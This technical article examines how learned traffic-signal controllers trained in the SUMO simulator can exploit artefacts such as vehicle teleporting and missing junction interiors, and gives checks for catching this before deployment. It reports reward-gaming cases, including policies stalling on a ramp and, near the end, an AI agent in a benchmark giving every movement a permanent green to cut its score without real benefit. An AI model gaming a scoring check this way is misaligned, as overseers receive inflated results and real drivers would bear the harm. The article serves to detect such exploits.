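# Do Simulator Exploits Carry Over to Real Traffic Signals? Checking Learned Controllers Before Deployment

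## How a signal controller is trained in a simulator, and what it means for an exploit to carry over

A traffic signal controller sets which streams of vehicles at a junction get a green light, and for how long. Most controllers in use follow timing plans that engineers drew up in advance, or simple rules that use data from detectors in the road. For about two decades, researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It changes the lights, receives a score for the result, and gradually makes high-scoring changes more often.

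Controllers are trained in a simulator because their choices early in training are close to random, and nobody wants to try those on live drivers. In a typical recent set-up, from *SPOTting the Future* (2026), a controller for one four-way junction trains for 100,000 steps of five seconds each, or about 139 hours of traffic. Evaluation usually happens in a simulator too, and most published gains are still gains in simulated traffic. At least one controller of this kind has been deployed. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020) reported in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* that their work on a junction in Greater Manchester had since gone on to manage real traffic. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) missed this when they wrote in *The Real Deal* that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed such a controller.

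Simulators contain shortcuts that roads don't have, and trial-and-error search is good at finding them. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy (the learned rule that picks the actions) can do very well in simulation just by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. A learned signal controller could do the same.

### What a microscopic simulator computes

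A microscopic simulator models each vehicle individually, while coarser models treat traffic as a flow with a speed and a density. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility) is the microscopic simulator signal researchers use most. CityFlow is an alternative written for reinforcement learning. According to Chen and colleagues, it simplifies the traffic greatly and runs about twenty times as fast as SUMO.

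The user supplies a road network and a list of vehicles with their departure times and routes. The simulator then advances time in fixed steps, which last one second by default in SUMO. The manual for Aimsun, another simulator, describes what happens in each step. For each vehicle, the program first applies a lane-changing rule if the vehicle needs to change lanes, then a car-following rule that calculates its new speed from its current speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead. After all the vehicles have moved, the program adds any new ones that are due. SUMO also has rules for crossing junctions.

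Each of these rules leaves something out. SUMO's *Basic Definition* page, which describes the program's inputs, gives a small example. By default, SUMO treats a vehicle's speed as constant within a step, so a car travelling at 4.5 metres per second that brakes to zero in the next step stops where it is. An optional setting carries it another 2.25 metres. Probably no controller has gained much from this difference, but controllers can gain much more from other simplifications.

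### How the controller learns

At each decision, the controller receives a description of the traffic, called the state. The default state in SUMO-RL, a software layer that connects SUMO to learning algorithms, is fairly standard. It includes the current phase (the set of movements that have green together) and whether the minimum green time has passed. For each incoming lane, it also includes the number of vehicles and the number queuing, both as a share of what the lane can hold. A vehicle counts as queuing when its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. Other designs add the waiting time on each lane.

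The controller's action is usually to choose the next phase. An ordinary four-arm junction has eight signalled movements, not counting right turns that may go at any time, and *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) shows that these combine into eight conflict-free pairs. The controller typically picks one of these pairs every five or ten seconds, and the simulator inserts the yellow light when the phase changes.

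After the action comes the reward, a single number. These are the common choices:

| Reward | What the program computes after a decision |
|---|---|
| Queue | Minus the number of stopped vehicles on the incoming lanes |
| Waiting time | Minus the time those vehicles have stood still, or the fall in that total since the last decision |
| Pressure | Minus the imbalance between traffic on the incoming and the outgoing lanes |
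| Speed | The average, over vehicles near the junction, of speed divided by the maximum allowed speed |

The controller learns to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *SPOTting the Future* sets γ to 0.99 with a decision every five seconds, so a reward five minutes (60 decisions) away keeps about 55% of its weight. A controller can therefore, in principle, learn to take actions whose rewards arrive several minutes later.

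Controllers are usually scored on average travel time, which is different from the reward used in training. Travel time is measured from the moment a vehicle enters the simulated network to the moment it leaves, so a vehicle that never finds room to enter has no travel time. It makes a poor reward because it is known only once the trip is over, after many decisions at many junctions. Researchers therefore train on a substitute they can compute immediately, often a weighted sum of several measures. Wei and colleagues point out that maximising such a sum is not guaranteed to minimise travel time.

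The choice of substitute has a large effect on how long vehicles wait. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained controllers for the same simulated Manchester junction on about eleven rewards and kept the best of ten training runs for each. When demand slightly exceeded the junction's capacity, the average vehicle stood still for 14.3 seconds under a speed reward weighted by demand, and for 29.2 seconds under a reward based on the change in waiting time. The second reward closely resembles SUMO-RL's default.

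### Artefacts, learned reliance and flawed rewards

People use "simulator exploit" loosely for three situations that call for different checks.

In the mildest case, an artefact (a feature of the simulator or its scoring with no counterpart in real traffic) raises the score of any controller. *SPOTting the Future* puts two seconds of yellow between phases. On real roads, the yellow and the all-red period after it can together take three to six seconds, according to Wei and colleagues. Any controller tested under the short setting, including a decades-old fixed plan, therefore gains one to four seconds at every phase change. The simulated travel times are too low, but a comparison between two controllers that change phase equally often is barely affected. *Physical AI* (2026) uses "objective gap" as the general term for success in simulation that is not real success. Its example is a robot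 credited with inserting a part to the right depth when the part would not hold in a real fixture.

The problem is worse when training has shaped the policy around the artefact. Suppose a controller trained with the two-second yellow learns to change phase 200 times an hour, because each change lost little time. With real clearance times, those changes would take up an extra 200 to 800 seconds of every hour, and a steadier controller that did worse in the simulator might well do better. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, describes a purer case. One simulator used longer time steps for creatures made of fewer cells. Evolution produced creatures with very few cells, whose feet sank into the ground between time steps. The physics engine pushed their feet back out, giving them free energy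 that let them vibrate across the floor.

An artefact in the simulator is not by itself evidence of this kind of reliance. As Aljalbout and colleagues note, a policy can transfer well from an inaccurate simulator if it is robust to the differences. Showing reliance requires checking what the policy does and whether that behaviour earns reward because of the artefact.

In the remaining situation, the reward itself is wrong, and would be wrong on the street too. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained a policy to drive a car that merges from a ramp onto a highway, in a simulator built on SUMO. They wanted short commutes but rewarded the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp and stay there. Average speed went up because the many cars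 on the highway no longer had to make room, while the people on the ramp were stuck. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later used the same merge as a test case, with the same result. A real car with that policy on a real ramp would raise the average speed in the same way. Pan and colleagues also found a true simulator bug in the same study. Some agents in an Atari game froze their plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, and collected reward for staying alive.

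The speed reward that failed on the ramp was the one that worked best at the Manchester junction. This is probably because the queue at a red light keeps growing and every stopped car lowers the average speed, whereas the ramp held few cars compared with the highway. It therefore makes little sense to classify a reward as safe or unsafe without considering where it will be used. Pan and colleagues' small and large networks also behaved differently, so finding no exploit in one controller does not show that a larger one trained on the same reward is free of them.

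For a deployment check, an exploit is behaviour that a controller has learned because a simulator artefact or a flaw in the score rewards it. If the score is inflated but the controller's behaviour hasn't changed, the problem is a measurement error, and correcting how the score is calculated fixes it.

### What can happen to an exploit at a real junction

The field controller may block the exploit before it affects the lights. This roadside device switches the lights and enforces minimum greens, clearance times and the permitted order of phases, whereas simulators generally let any phase follow any other. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) took controllers trained without restrictions on phase order and imposed the phase rules that US agencies use in the field. Some of the rule sets prohibited about 43% of the phase changes. When a controller requested a prohibited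 change, the test environment ignored the request and kept the current phase. So if a policy has learned to switch to a turning phase out of order, clear three cars and switch back, the field controller would block the first switch.

Refusal is not entirely safe, though, because the phase already running gets a longer green, which the policy did not choose. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues avoided this problem by training against an emulated field controller from the start. Their policy could request only two of the junction's four stages (the British term for phases), and the emulator determined when the lights changed to the requested stage and which stages they passed through on the way.

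In other cases the field controller accepts every command and the lights behave as they did in the simulator, but the benefit disappears. For example, a controller may learn to keep a quiet side street at red almost permanently where it crosses a busy main road. In SUMO this can carry little penalty, because by default SUMO removes a vehicle that has stood at the front of a queue for more than 300 seconds and puts it back further along its route. Time spent waiting at a red light counts towards the 300 seconds, and SUMO has no option to exempt it, as Mirko explained to a user on the SUMO mailing list in *Teleport and traffic lights*. On a real street the vehicles stay in the queue, so the main road flows as well as it did in simulation, but the side street fills up and the good average from the simulator no longer holds. If the field program has a maximum green time, it will cut the hold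 short, which makes this case a partial refusal.

An exploit is hardest to catch when both the behaviour and its apparent benefit carry over to the street. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, describe roads that widen into short turning bays just before the stop line. Queue measurements there cover each lane only from the stop line back to where the lane begins. A controller that minimises the measured queues may therefore hold vehicles further upstream, where they are not counted. If the simulated detectors match the real ones, the controller will do the same on the street, and the measured queues will again be low. A more realistic simulator does not help, because it reproduces the same gap in detection. Pan and colleagues describe a city-wide version, in which a city that monitors speeds only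 on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Whether an exploit carries over therefore depends on whether the behaviour transfers and whether the benefit does. The behaviour can be checked in a log of the phases that the lamps actually showed. Whether the benefit transfers depends on which vehicles are counted. Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap of a policy π as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the policy's expected total reward in each environment. For the side street held at red, J_real includes drivers whom the simulator would have removed, so the gap is wide and reveals the problem. For the short turning bays, J_sim and J_real leave out the same vehicles, so the gap can be close to zero while people sit in an unmeasured queue. A small gap is reassuring only if the measurements on the street include the vehicles that the simulator's score left out.

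Checks on a controller are best run roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The first is to examine the simulator's own records of how many vehicles it removed, what vehicles did inside the junction, and how many the score never counted. If any of these looks suspicious, the next step is to switch off the artefact or penalise the controller for it, and see how much of the reported gain remains. The controller can then be run in a second simulator that makes different simplifications. After that come tests with signal hardware, which show which requests a field controller will accept, and with scale models, which replace simulated vehicles with physical ones. Trials at real intersections come last because only they put real drivers at risk.

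## Checking for vehicles that the simulator removes

The first thing to check in the simulator's records is how many vehicles it removed. SUMO removes stuck vehicles, which its documentation calls teleporting, because a single jam could otherwise stop a whole network for the rest of the run. Real drivers in a jam reverse, squeeze past each other or turn off, but simulated drivers mostly can't. However, the rule doesn't distinguish between cars stuck in a jam and cars that the signal controller has never given a green light.

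### What SUMO does with a stuck vehicle

The rule applies to the vehicle at the front of a queue before a junction. SUMO times how long this vehicle's speed stays below 0.1 metres per second, and resets the timer when the vehicle moves faster. Time spent at a scheduled stop, such as a bus stop, doesn't count. Once the time passes a threshold, 300 seconds by default, SUMO treats the vehicle as gridlocked and takes it off the road.

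SUMO then tries to put the vehicle on the next road section of its route. It looks on the lane with the least traffic for a gap that leaves safe distances in front and behind. If it finds one, it inserts the vehicle there, at the maximum allowed speed if possible. Otherwise, it holds the vehicle in an invisible buffer outside the network for as long as the vehicle would need to cross that section at the section's average speed, then tries the following section. This repeats until SUMO finds a gap or the route ends. If the route ends first, the vehicle leaves the simulation. A car stuck at one red light may therefore skip several junctions, and it may teleport more than once in a run.

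Waiting at a red light counts toward the teleport threshold like any other standstill. Federico De Falco, a SUMO user, lowered the threshold in a very crowded simulation to avoid long deadlocks, and reported on the project's mailing list in July 2025 that vehicles waiting at traffic lights were teleporting too. A conventional fixed plan is unlikely to cause this at the default threshold. If a plan gives each of eight phases 30 seconds, including three seconds of yellow, the longest red lasts 210 seconds, which is below the default threshold. A learned controller that may choose any phase at every decision has no limit on how long a red can last.

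SUMO prints a warning for each removal, with the vehicle, the lane, the time and a reason. "Jam" means there was no space on the next road, and "yield" means the vehicle found no gap in the priority traffic. The documented list of reasons has no entry for a red traffic light, so cars held at red must appear under one of the other labels. To find them, a checker has to compare the lane and time in each warning with the log of signal phases. If the lane's signal was red for the whole 300 seconds before the removal, the controller caused it.

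Collisions also lead to teleporting, and by default there is no waiting period. SUMO's *Safety* page lists four settings for what happens after a collision. Under the default, the rear vehicle moves at once to the next road section of its route. The alternatives are to remove both vehicles, to print a warning only, or to do nothing. A further option keeps the vehicles standing for a fixed time first, so that a pile-up can form. A registered collision may be only a near miss, because by default SUMO counts any gap smaller than the vehicle's minimum gap, normally 2.5 metres. (It doesn't look for collisions inside the junction at all unless the user switches that check on.)

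Signal timing can cause some of these collisions. If the yellow is too short for the speed of the traffic, cars brake hard and may be hit from behind, and the car behind then skips the junction. A controller that changes phase often under a short yellow could get a few cars past the junction this way without their driving through it. There should be few such cars, since SUMO's default driving model avoids collisions, but the count should include them.

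Only some of SUMO's output files report removals. The aggregated output for roads and lanes (meanData) counts teleports. The trajectory output (fcd-output), which records where each vehicle is at every step, leaves vehicles out while they are teleporting. Queues and waiting times calculated from trajectories therefore omit those vehicles during that time, and a replay of the file would show a queue getting shorter for no apparent reason.

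The summary at the end of a run also lists the number of teleports and their causes. SUMO's *21Nov2025* (2025), a log of the project's automated tests, includes a run on a Hamburg network with one teleport, caused by a collision. The averages below it cover 4,644 vehicles, which is the 5,902 that had entered the network minus the 1,258 that were still driving. Teleported vehicles have no separate category, and once one finishes its trip, its travel time is included in the average.

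### A side street with ten cars an hour

An invented example shows how much the rule can matter. A busy main road crosses a side street where ten cars arrive in an hour, one every 360 seconds from the start of the hour. To let one of them out, the controller must stop the main road for r = 13 seconds. Vehicles arrive on the main road at q per second and, when its light is green, can leave at up to s = 1 per second.

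During the 13 seconds, a queue of qr vehicles builds up on the main road. When the light turns green again, the queue shrinks by s − q vehicles per second, so it takes another qr/(s − q) seconds to clear. The total delay is the area of a triangle, with the longest queue as its height and the time from the start of red to the end of the queue as its base:

delay = ½ · qr · (r + qr/(s − q)) = q r² / (2(1 − q/s)) vehicle-seconds

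A vehicle-second is one vehicle delayed by one second. When q is 95% of s, the queue grows to about 12 vehicles and takes another 247 seconds to clear. Letting out one side-street car adds about 1,605 vehicle-seconds of delay, and letting out all ten adds about 16,050, not counting the few seconds those cars wait.

The controller could also keep the side street at red for the whole hour. With teleporting on, each car waits 300 seconds and is removed before the next one arrives, so the total wait is 3,000 vehicle-seconds. With teleporting off, the first car waits 3,600 seconds, the second 3,240, and so on down to 360, for a total of 19,800 vehicle-seconds. Turning teleporting on therefore changes the best policy from serving every car to never serving the side street.

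This reversal can also occur when the main road is a little further from saturation. With teleporting, ignoring the side street scores better than serving it once q passes about 0.78 s. Without teleporting, q must pass about 0.96 s in a one-hour run. Between these two values, the policy that scores better in the simulator with teleporting would be the wrong one on the street.

The length of the run also matters, because with teleporting the delay from never serving the side street grows in proportion to the number of cars, whereas in a real queue it grows roughly with the square of the time. Over two hours at 0.95 s, that delay is 6,000 vehicle-seconds with teleporting and 75,600 without, compared with about 32,100 for serving every car.

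All of this would be hard to detect from a score. About 3,430 vehicles use the junction in the hour, so the policy that strands the side street improves the average by only about 3.8 seconds per vehicle, which looks like a believable gain from better timing.

A controller could learn this policy by trial and error, even with no information about teleporting in the state. It only has to leave the side street at red for five minutes a few times during training, because the higher reward then reinforces that behavior. A reward based on the change in waiting time, like SUMO-RL's default, may make this easier. Such a reward penalizes the controller as a car waits in the lane and returns the same amount when the car leaves. A teleported car also leaves the lane, so the controller gets the full 300 seconds back, as if it had served the car.

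The example is simplified. Arrivals on real roads are uneven, so interrupting a nearly full main road would cause even more delay, and many field controllers would end the long red automatically.

### Teleport counts in a published comparison

Nguyen and colleagues are unusually open about teleporting in their 2026 study of signal control under incidents. They kept the 300-second rule so that gridlocks unrelated to the incidents would clear. They exempted the vehicles that block the road in an incident and those queuing directly behind them, because SUMO would otherwise have removed the disruption they wanted to study. They included teleported vehicles in all their averages, with their full travel time, and published how many vehicles SUMO teleported under each controller.

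The study compares eight controllers on two networks. Fixed-Time gives each phase 30 seconds in turn, and MaxPressure is a hand-written rule that picks the phase with the largest difference between incoming and outgoing queues. IDQN, IPPO, MPLight, FMA2C and CoSLight are learned policies. GNN-MPC, the study's new method, plans ahead with a learned model of the traffic. The first network is a grid of 16 junctions, and its most severe scenario is E3. In E3, one incident blocks two of a road's three lanes, another closes a whole road, and both incidents last beyond the end of the hour. The second network reproduces 21 signalled junctions in the German city of Ingolstadt. The study measures travel times from each vehicle's scheduled departure.

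| Controller | Teleports per run, grid E3 | Travel time, grid E3 (s) | Teleports per run, Ingolstadt | Travel time, Ingolstadt (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 117.4 | 572.5 | 62–92 | 307.9 |
| MaxPressure | 42.0 | 282.1 | 17–42 | 309.5 |
| IPPO | 29.4 | 341.2 | 9–28 | 322.7 |
| MPLight | 6.8 | 233.4 | 35–84 | 339.5 |
| CoSLight | 5.6 | 265.4 | 66–97 | 477.1 |
| GNN-MPC | 2.0 | 207.8 | 15–21 | 232.8 |
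| FMA2C | 0 | 276.5 | 9–28 | 313.4 |
| Fixed-Time | 0 | 348.9 | 9–28 | 332.8 |

(For Ingolstadt, the study gives IPPO, FMA2C and Fixed-Time a single shared range.)

In E3, IDQN had 117.4 teleports, equal to about 8% of the 1,473 scheduled vehicles, while Fixed-Time had none on the same roads with the same demand. Nguyen and colleagues note that teleporting clears congestion that a controller has caused, so it tends to favour the controllers with the most teleports. Keeping the removed vehicles in the average doesn't correct for this, because teleporting mainly benefits the vehicles behind them, which get an emptier road.

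But IDQN still had by far the worst travel time in E3. Gridlock most likely caused both the long travel times and the teleports. The version of IDQN in the comparison had trained without incidents. It did well in three of the four milder grid scenarios, with travel times of 149 to 156 seconds, but broke down when a closed road rerouted traffic in ways its training had not included. Without teleporting, its travel time would probably have been even longer.

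The counts do not show that any of these controllers had learned to rely on teleporting. The learned policies had the opportunity, since they all trained with the rule switched on. But MaxPressure, which has no training, had the second-highest count in E3. A high count can come from bad control, an unusual situation or a learned habit, and the total is not enough to tell which.

The teleport counts can show which leads are too large for teleporting to explain. As a rough test, the lead in seconds times the number of vehicles, divided by the number of extra teleports, gives the delay that each removal must have saved to explain the whole lead. In E3, IPPO beat Fixed-Time by 7.7 seconds with 29.4 more teleports, which comes to about 390 vehicle-seconds per removal. Each removal in the side-street example saved about 1,300, so teleporting could easily account for IPPO's entire lead. It could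 just as easily explain IDQN's second place in Ingolstadt, where IDQN was 1.6 seconds ahead of MaxPressure with roughly 50 more teleports per run, or about 140 vehicle-seconds per removal.

Teleports are unlikely to explain GNN-MPC's lead. It beat FMA2C in E3 by 69 seconds with two more teleports, and to account for that gap, each extra teleport would have to have saved about 50,000 vehicle-seconds. The teleport rule can only have narrowed GNN-MPC's lead over controllers that had more teleports.

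### Choosing a setting, and what each one costs

A negative threshold (`--time-to-teleport -1`) switches off teleporting for gridlock. Collisions still cause teleports unless the user also changes `--collision.action`. With both off, vehicles stranded on a side street stay there and count toward the score. However, gridlock also becomes permanent. If the cars at four neighbouring junctions each wait for space that the next group occupies, none of them will ever move again, and a checker can learn very little about the controller from the rest of the run.

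Some of these deadlocks are also faults of the simulator. SUMO's developers acknowledge that its lane-changing model sometimes leaves two vehicles blocking each other as each tries to enter the other's lane. With teleporting off, one such deadlock can ruin a controller's entire run, though real drivers would resolve it in seconds. Turning teleporting off therefore removes an artefact that improves scores but exposes one that worsens them.

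*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) presents T-REX, a test framework built on SUMO that disables the teleport rule. T-REX still teleports any car standing where an incident is to be placed. Disabling the rule suits the framework's purpose, which is to see how queues spread from a blocked road. But it may also have let traffic lock up under MaxPressure on the Ingolstadt network. Without incidents, MaxPressure averaged 551 seconds there, compared with 295 for a fixed plan and 327 for a controller that picked phases at random. With incidents, it again averaged 551 seconds, as might be expected if the network had already locked up without them.

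The same group's 2026 study kept teleporting on, and MaxPressure beat the fixed plan on that network, with a travel time of 309.5 seconds against 332.8. Teleporting may not explain the reversal, because the two studies also differ in their fixed plans, incidents and measures of travel time. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the absolute values. Isolating the effect of teleporting requires a comparison that changes only that setting.

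Lengthening the threshold is a compromise that helps less than one might expect. In the side-street example, doubling it to 600 seconds raises the recorded delay for never serving the side street from 3,000 to 10,800 vehicle-seconds, because cars queue behind one another and each has to wait its turn at the front. That is still well below the 16,050 vehicle-seconds for serving them. Serving the cars becomes the better choice only when the threshold reaches about 1,200 seconds, which would let a real deadlock block its junction for a third of the hour. Shortening the threshold is worse, as the user on the mailing list found, because a threshold shorter than the longest ordinary red removes cars that are just waiting for their turn.

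SUMO can also delete stuck vehicles (`--time-to-teleport.remove`). This avoids having cars reappear at speed further down the road, but it makes a controller look better than any other setting does. A deleted car takes up no space at later junctions, and it may also be left out of the score if the score covers only completed trips.

The remaining option is to keep the rule and count the removals. This needs no setup and keeps training stable, but the score will be better than it should be unless it includes a penalty for removals. RSI-Bench's *City-Wide Signal Coordination*, a benchmark task in which an AI agent has to retime about 600 junctions in a simulated city, includes such a penalty. Its scoring formula takes the delay of the vehicles that arrive and adds 160 seconds for every teleport, which equals the task's teleport threshold.

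A penalty of that size is probably too small to deter a controller that gains from removals. In the side-street example, a penalty equal to the threshold would raise the delay counted against the controller for never serving the side street from 3,000 to 6,000 vehicle-seconds, and it would still score far better than if it served the street. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed about 1,300 vehicle-seconds per car. The right penalty depends on how much delay each removal saves everyone else, which varies from junction to junction, so any fixed penalty will be too low at some junctions and too high at others.

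There is a good reason to leave the teleport rule on during training. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Topology-Assisted Spatio-Temporal Pattern Disentangling*, trained controllers for up to 92 junctions at once in simulated Shenzhen, Shanghai and Hangzhou. Rare events such as collisions gave some vehicles unrealistically long delays. The usual remedy is to restart the simulation, but frequent restarts give the controllers less varied traffic to learn from. They therefore set a waiting limit beyond which a vehicle teleports, and divided the waiting-time part of the reward by the same limit to keep its scale steady.

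As a side effect, the rule caps how much any one vehicle can count against the controller. A driver left waiting for an hour counts no more against it than one who waits just up to the limit. T-REX has no such cap, but its controllers have to learn in a network where one early mistake can block the roads until the end of the run. Training with the rule on and scoring with it both on and off avoids having to choose between the two, but requires some extra simulation.

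### Has a controller learned to use removal?

None of the signal-control studies named so far documents a controller that learned to strand vehicles because the simulator would remove them. Li and colleagues come closest. In Shanghai and Hangzhou, the simplest version of their method earned the highest rewards late in training, while the number of vehicles on the roads fell markedly. They suspect that the controller found a shortcut. Their reward includes pressure, which a controller can keep low by congesting the incoming and outgoing lanes alike.

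They blame the pressure reward for this and do not mention teleporting as a cause. But such congestion would make vehicles hit the waiting limit, and SUMO would then move them off the road into its buffer, so removals could have contributed to the fall. Blocked entry roads that kept new vehicles out could also have contributed. A count of teleports during training would help separate these explanations.

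Travel time would not have revealed the problem. In Hangzhou, the average was 309.82 seconds for the suspect controller and 309.80 seconds for the full method, but these averages include only vehicles that completed their trips.

Evidence that a controller has learned to rely on teleporting would have to come from the pattern of removals. If it has, removals should become more frequent as its reward rises during training. They should also keep occurring on the same minor approaches, under an unbroken red, while the crossing road flows freely. In gridlock, removals come in bursts spread over neighbouring junctions, and many of the cars have a green light but no space ahead of them. By comparing the warnings with the phase log, a checker can usually tell within about an hour which of the two happened, before running any new simulation.

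## Checking what happens inside the junction

Even if SUMO removes no vehicles, simulated cars can cross a junction in ways real cars can't. Depending on the settings, they may jump from one side to the other or weave through a crossing stream that has a green light at the same time. Either behavior can make the junction appear to handle more traffic than it could on the street.

### Junctions without an interior

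In a standard SUMO network, each path through a junction has its own internal lane, which runs from the stop line to the exit road. Vehicles drive along it much as they do on any other lane. Users can leave these lanes out when building the network or ignore them when starting a run, in both cases with the option `--no-internal-links`. According to SUMO's *Intersections* page, vehicles then still stop at red lights and yield on minor roads, but once past the stop line they instantly appear on the other side. They can't block the junction, wait inside it to turn left, or collide there.

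The two options affect trip length differently. If the user builds the network without internal lanes, SUMO lengthens each road to reach from one junction centre to the next, so routes stay about the right length. If the network has internal lanes and the user only ignores them, SUMO does not make up for the missing distance. At a junction 25 metres across, a car doing 50 km/h then saves 1.8 seconds, or 18 seconds on a trip through ten junctions. Turning cars save a little more, because SUMO slows them down only on internal lanes. The speed limit there is √(5.5r) metres per second, where r is the turning radius in metres, or about 27 km/h for a 10-metre radius.

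The shorter trips help every controller about equally, but the missing interior also favours a controller that changes phase often, just as a short yellow does. On a real road, the first cars in the new stream have to wait for the last cars of the old one to clear the junction, and a simulation without internal lanes leaves out that delay.

A checker can see whether a network has internal lanes by opening it in SUMO's graphical interface and pressing Ctrl+J, which hides the junction shapes. Any internal lanes will then appear as narrow lanes inside the junctions. The checker should also look for the option in the command that starts the run.

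Researchers sometimes remove the junction interior from a simulation on purpose. In *Congested Urban Networks Tend to Be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, Laval and Zhou (2020) argue that in very heavy congestion a street grid carries about the same flow whatever its signals do. They show this in a very simple traffic model, and an appendix repeats the experiment in SUMO on a grid of 81 junctions, with matching results. To reach high densities in SUMO without gridlock, they removed the internal lanes, kept queues from spilling back from the next road, and changed how SUMO routes vehicles.

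The appendix discloses these changes, but they weaken its results as evidence about real streets. One of the main ways a signal can do harm in heavy traffic is by letting cars into a junction they can't leave, where they block the cross street. That can't happen in this version of SUMO, so it is less surprising that the choice of signal control made little difference.

Laval and Zhou's simple model also has no junction interior and no yellow light. When few drivers turned and blocks were short, the trained policy kept some parallel streets permanently green and everything else permanently red. This carried more traffic in congestion than always serving the longest queue, though Laval and Zhou call it impractical. It is a documented case of controllers learning to exploit their reward rather than a flaw in the simulator. They were rewarded for the average flow through the junction. Like the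 average speed in Pan and colleagues' highway merge, that average can rise while some drivers never move.

### Waiting in the junction and blocking it

A left-turning car often has a permissive green, which means it may go but has to yield to oncoming traffic. SUMO handles this by splitting the car's internal lane in two at a point called an internal junction. If the car's light isn't red and no other vehicle is blocking the junction, the car can drive up to that point and wait there for a gap.

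At signalled junctions, SUMO's network builder creates these waiting points for streams that have a permissive green in the signal plan it reads. If a controller later gives a permissive green to a turn that always had its own protected phase in that plan, the turn will probably have no waiting point. The first turning car would then wait at the stop line and hold up everyone behind it.

In *A deep reinforcement learning solution to help reduce the cost*, Magnana, Rivano and Chiabaut (2023) tested separate green phases for cyclists at a simulated junction with traffic counts from a Paris boulevard. They banned all left turns, writing that SUMO does not let turning cars wait in the middle of the junction. This contradicts SUMO's documentation, and it isn't clear why they didn't get this behaviour. The extra phases raised average waiting by 25% under their learned controller and by 71% under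 a conventional one that responds to detectors. The ban applied to both controllers, so it doesn't obviously favour the learned one, but it made the simulated junction easier to control than a real one where drivers turn left.

By default, SUMO's drivers also stay out of a junction if they are likely to get stuck in it. Most places require this by law, but real drivers don't always comply. The default therefore prevents blockages that a controller could cause on real streets by giving green to a road with a full exit. In the simulator, the cars wait behind the stop line, and the cross street can still move when it gets its turn.

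A user can switch this behaviour off for the whole network (`--default.junctions.keep-clear false`) or for a single path through a junction. A third setting, `jmIgnoreKeepClearTime`, makes drivers enter anyway after waiting a given number of seconds, which is probably the closest to how impatient people drive.

The option `--ignore-junction-blocker` has the opposite effect. After a set time, vehicles ignore any vehicle that is blocking the junction on a crossing lane. SUMO offers this to model drivers who eventually find a way around an obstacle, but the simulated cars in effect drive through it. With a value of a few seconds, a blocked junction therefore causes almost no delay. A checker who finds this option in a run should ask why the user chose that value.

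SUMO's drivers are cautious by default, which can also make a controller look worse. In *Issue of Vehicles Stopping at Intersections*, an exchange on the SUMO mailing list in October 2024, SeokHwan Choi described buses in the Ingolstadt network that stood still on green under two learned controllers, MPLight and IDQN, but not when SUMO ran without them. According to the reply, vehicles may stop on green if other traffic is still in their way inside the junction. Changing the junction type to `traffic_light_unregulated` would prevent this but make the model less realistic. Making that change so that training runs smoothly also removes the penalty for badly timed phase changes.

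### Which collisions SUMO registers

SUMO's drivers try to avoid collisions inside a junction, whatever colour their light is. A driver with a priority green, who doesn't have to yield, crosses without slowing down unless another vehicle is still in the junction and in the way. Signal timings that would cause crashes on a real road may therefore cause only short delays in the simulation.

SUMO's optional check for collisions inside a junction, `--collision.check-junctions`, looks for vehicles whose shapes overlap, but it never registers collisions at junctions of type "unregulated". SUMO always registers collisions just beyond the junction. A report of zero collisions is therefore little evidence that none happened inside the junction, unless the user switched the check on and the junction type allows it.

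The check also produces false alarms. In May 2017, Joerg Schweizer of the University of Bologna wrote to the SUMO mailing list about a simple four-arm junction without signals. With 750 vehicles an hour, his simulation had eight collisions an hour, or 25 when the vehicles arrived in bunches. Making the drivers as cautious as possible had not helped. Jakob, one of SUMO's developers, replied that the check is very sensitive to the geometry of the internal lanes and, if they are too tight, may report collisions even though the vehicles are behaving correctly. He added that collisions SUMO detects without the check point to unsafe traffic lights, unsafe driver settings or a bug.

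It therefore helps to run a conservative fixed plan first, with long clearance times and no permissive turns. Any collisions inside the junction under that plan are probably false alarms, so only a higher count under the learned controller is informative. It also helps to set `--collision.action warn`, so that false alarms don't teleport vehicles and change the traffic.

### Giving green to conflicting streams

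If simulated drivers resolve conflicts themselves, a controller can serve more traffic by giving several conflicting streams green at once. Suppose two crossing streams can each discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour on an uninterrupted green. With a 90-second cycle and five seconds lost at each of the two phase changes, a normal signal has 80 useful seconds per cycle and can serve 1,600 vehicles an hour in total. If both streams have a permanent priority green, they lose no time to phase changes, and drivers slow down only when another vehicle is in the way. If the simulated junction has no internal lanes, vehicles are never in each other's way, so the two streams together could discharge up to 3,600 vehicles an hour.

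An AI agent found this exploit in the city-wide task from RSI-Bench. The task does not check signal plans for conflicting greens or short yellows, and its cost formula does not penalize collisions. RSI-Bench lets an agent test its ideas on visible traffic as often as its budget allows, then scores the final version once on traffic the agent has never seen.

About 11 minutes into its run, one agent gave every movement in the city a permanent priority green. It described the idea in its log as "Stop scheduling the city, let SUMO's right-of-way rules arbitrate". On the lighter visible traffic, the quantity it was trying to minimize fell by 23%, from 22.4 million to 17.3 million. In the version it submitted, only some U-turns had to yield. That version scored 0.814 on the hidden traffic, on a scale where lower is better and the city's original timing scores 1. The benchmark's reference solution,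 a max-pressure controller, scored 0.945, and the other four published runs scored between 0.881 and 0.939.

The agent also tried making every movement permissive, so that all drivers had to yield. This cut the cost to 18.2 million, achieving about 82% of the gain from priority greens. Some of that improvement might be real, because in light traffic a junction can work better without signals. But SUMO's drivers yield more reliably than any real group of drivers, and the cost formula would not measure what happens when a driver fails to yield.

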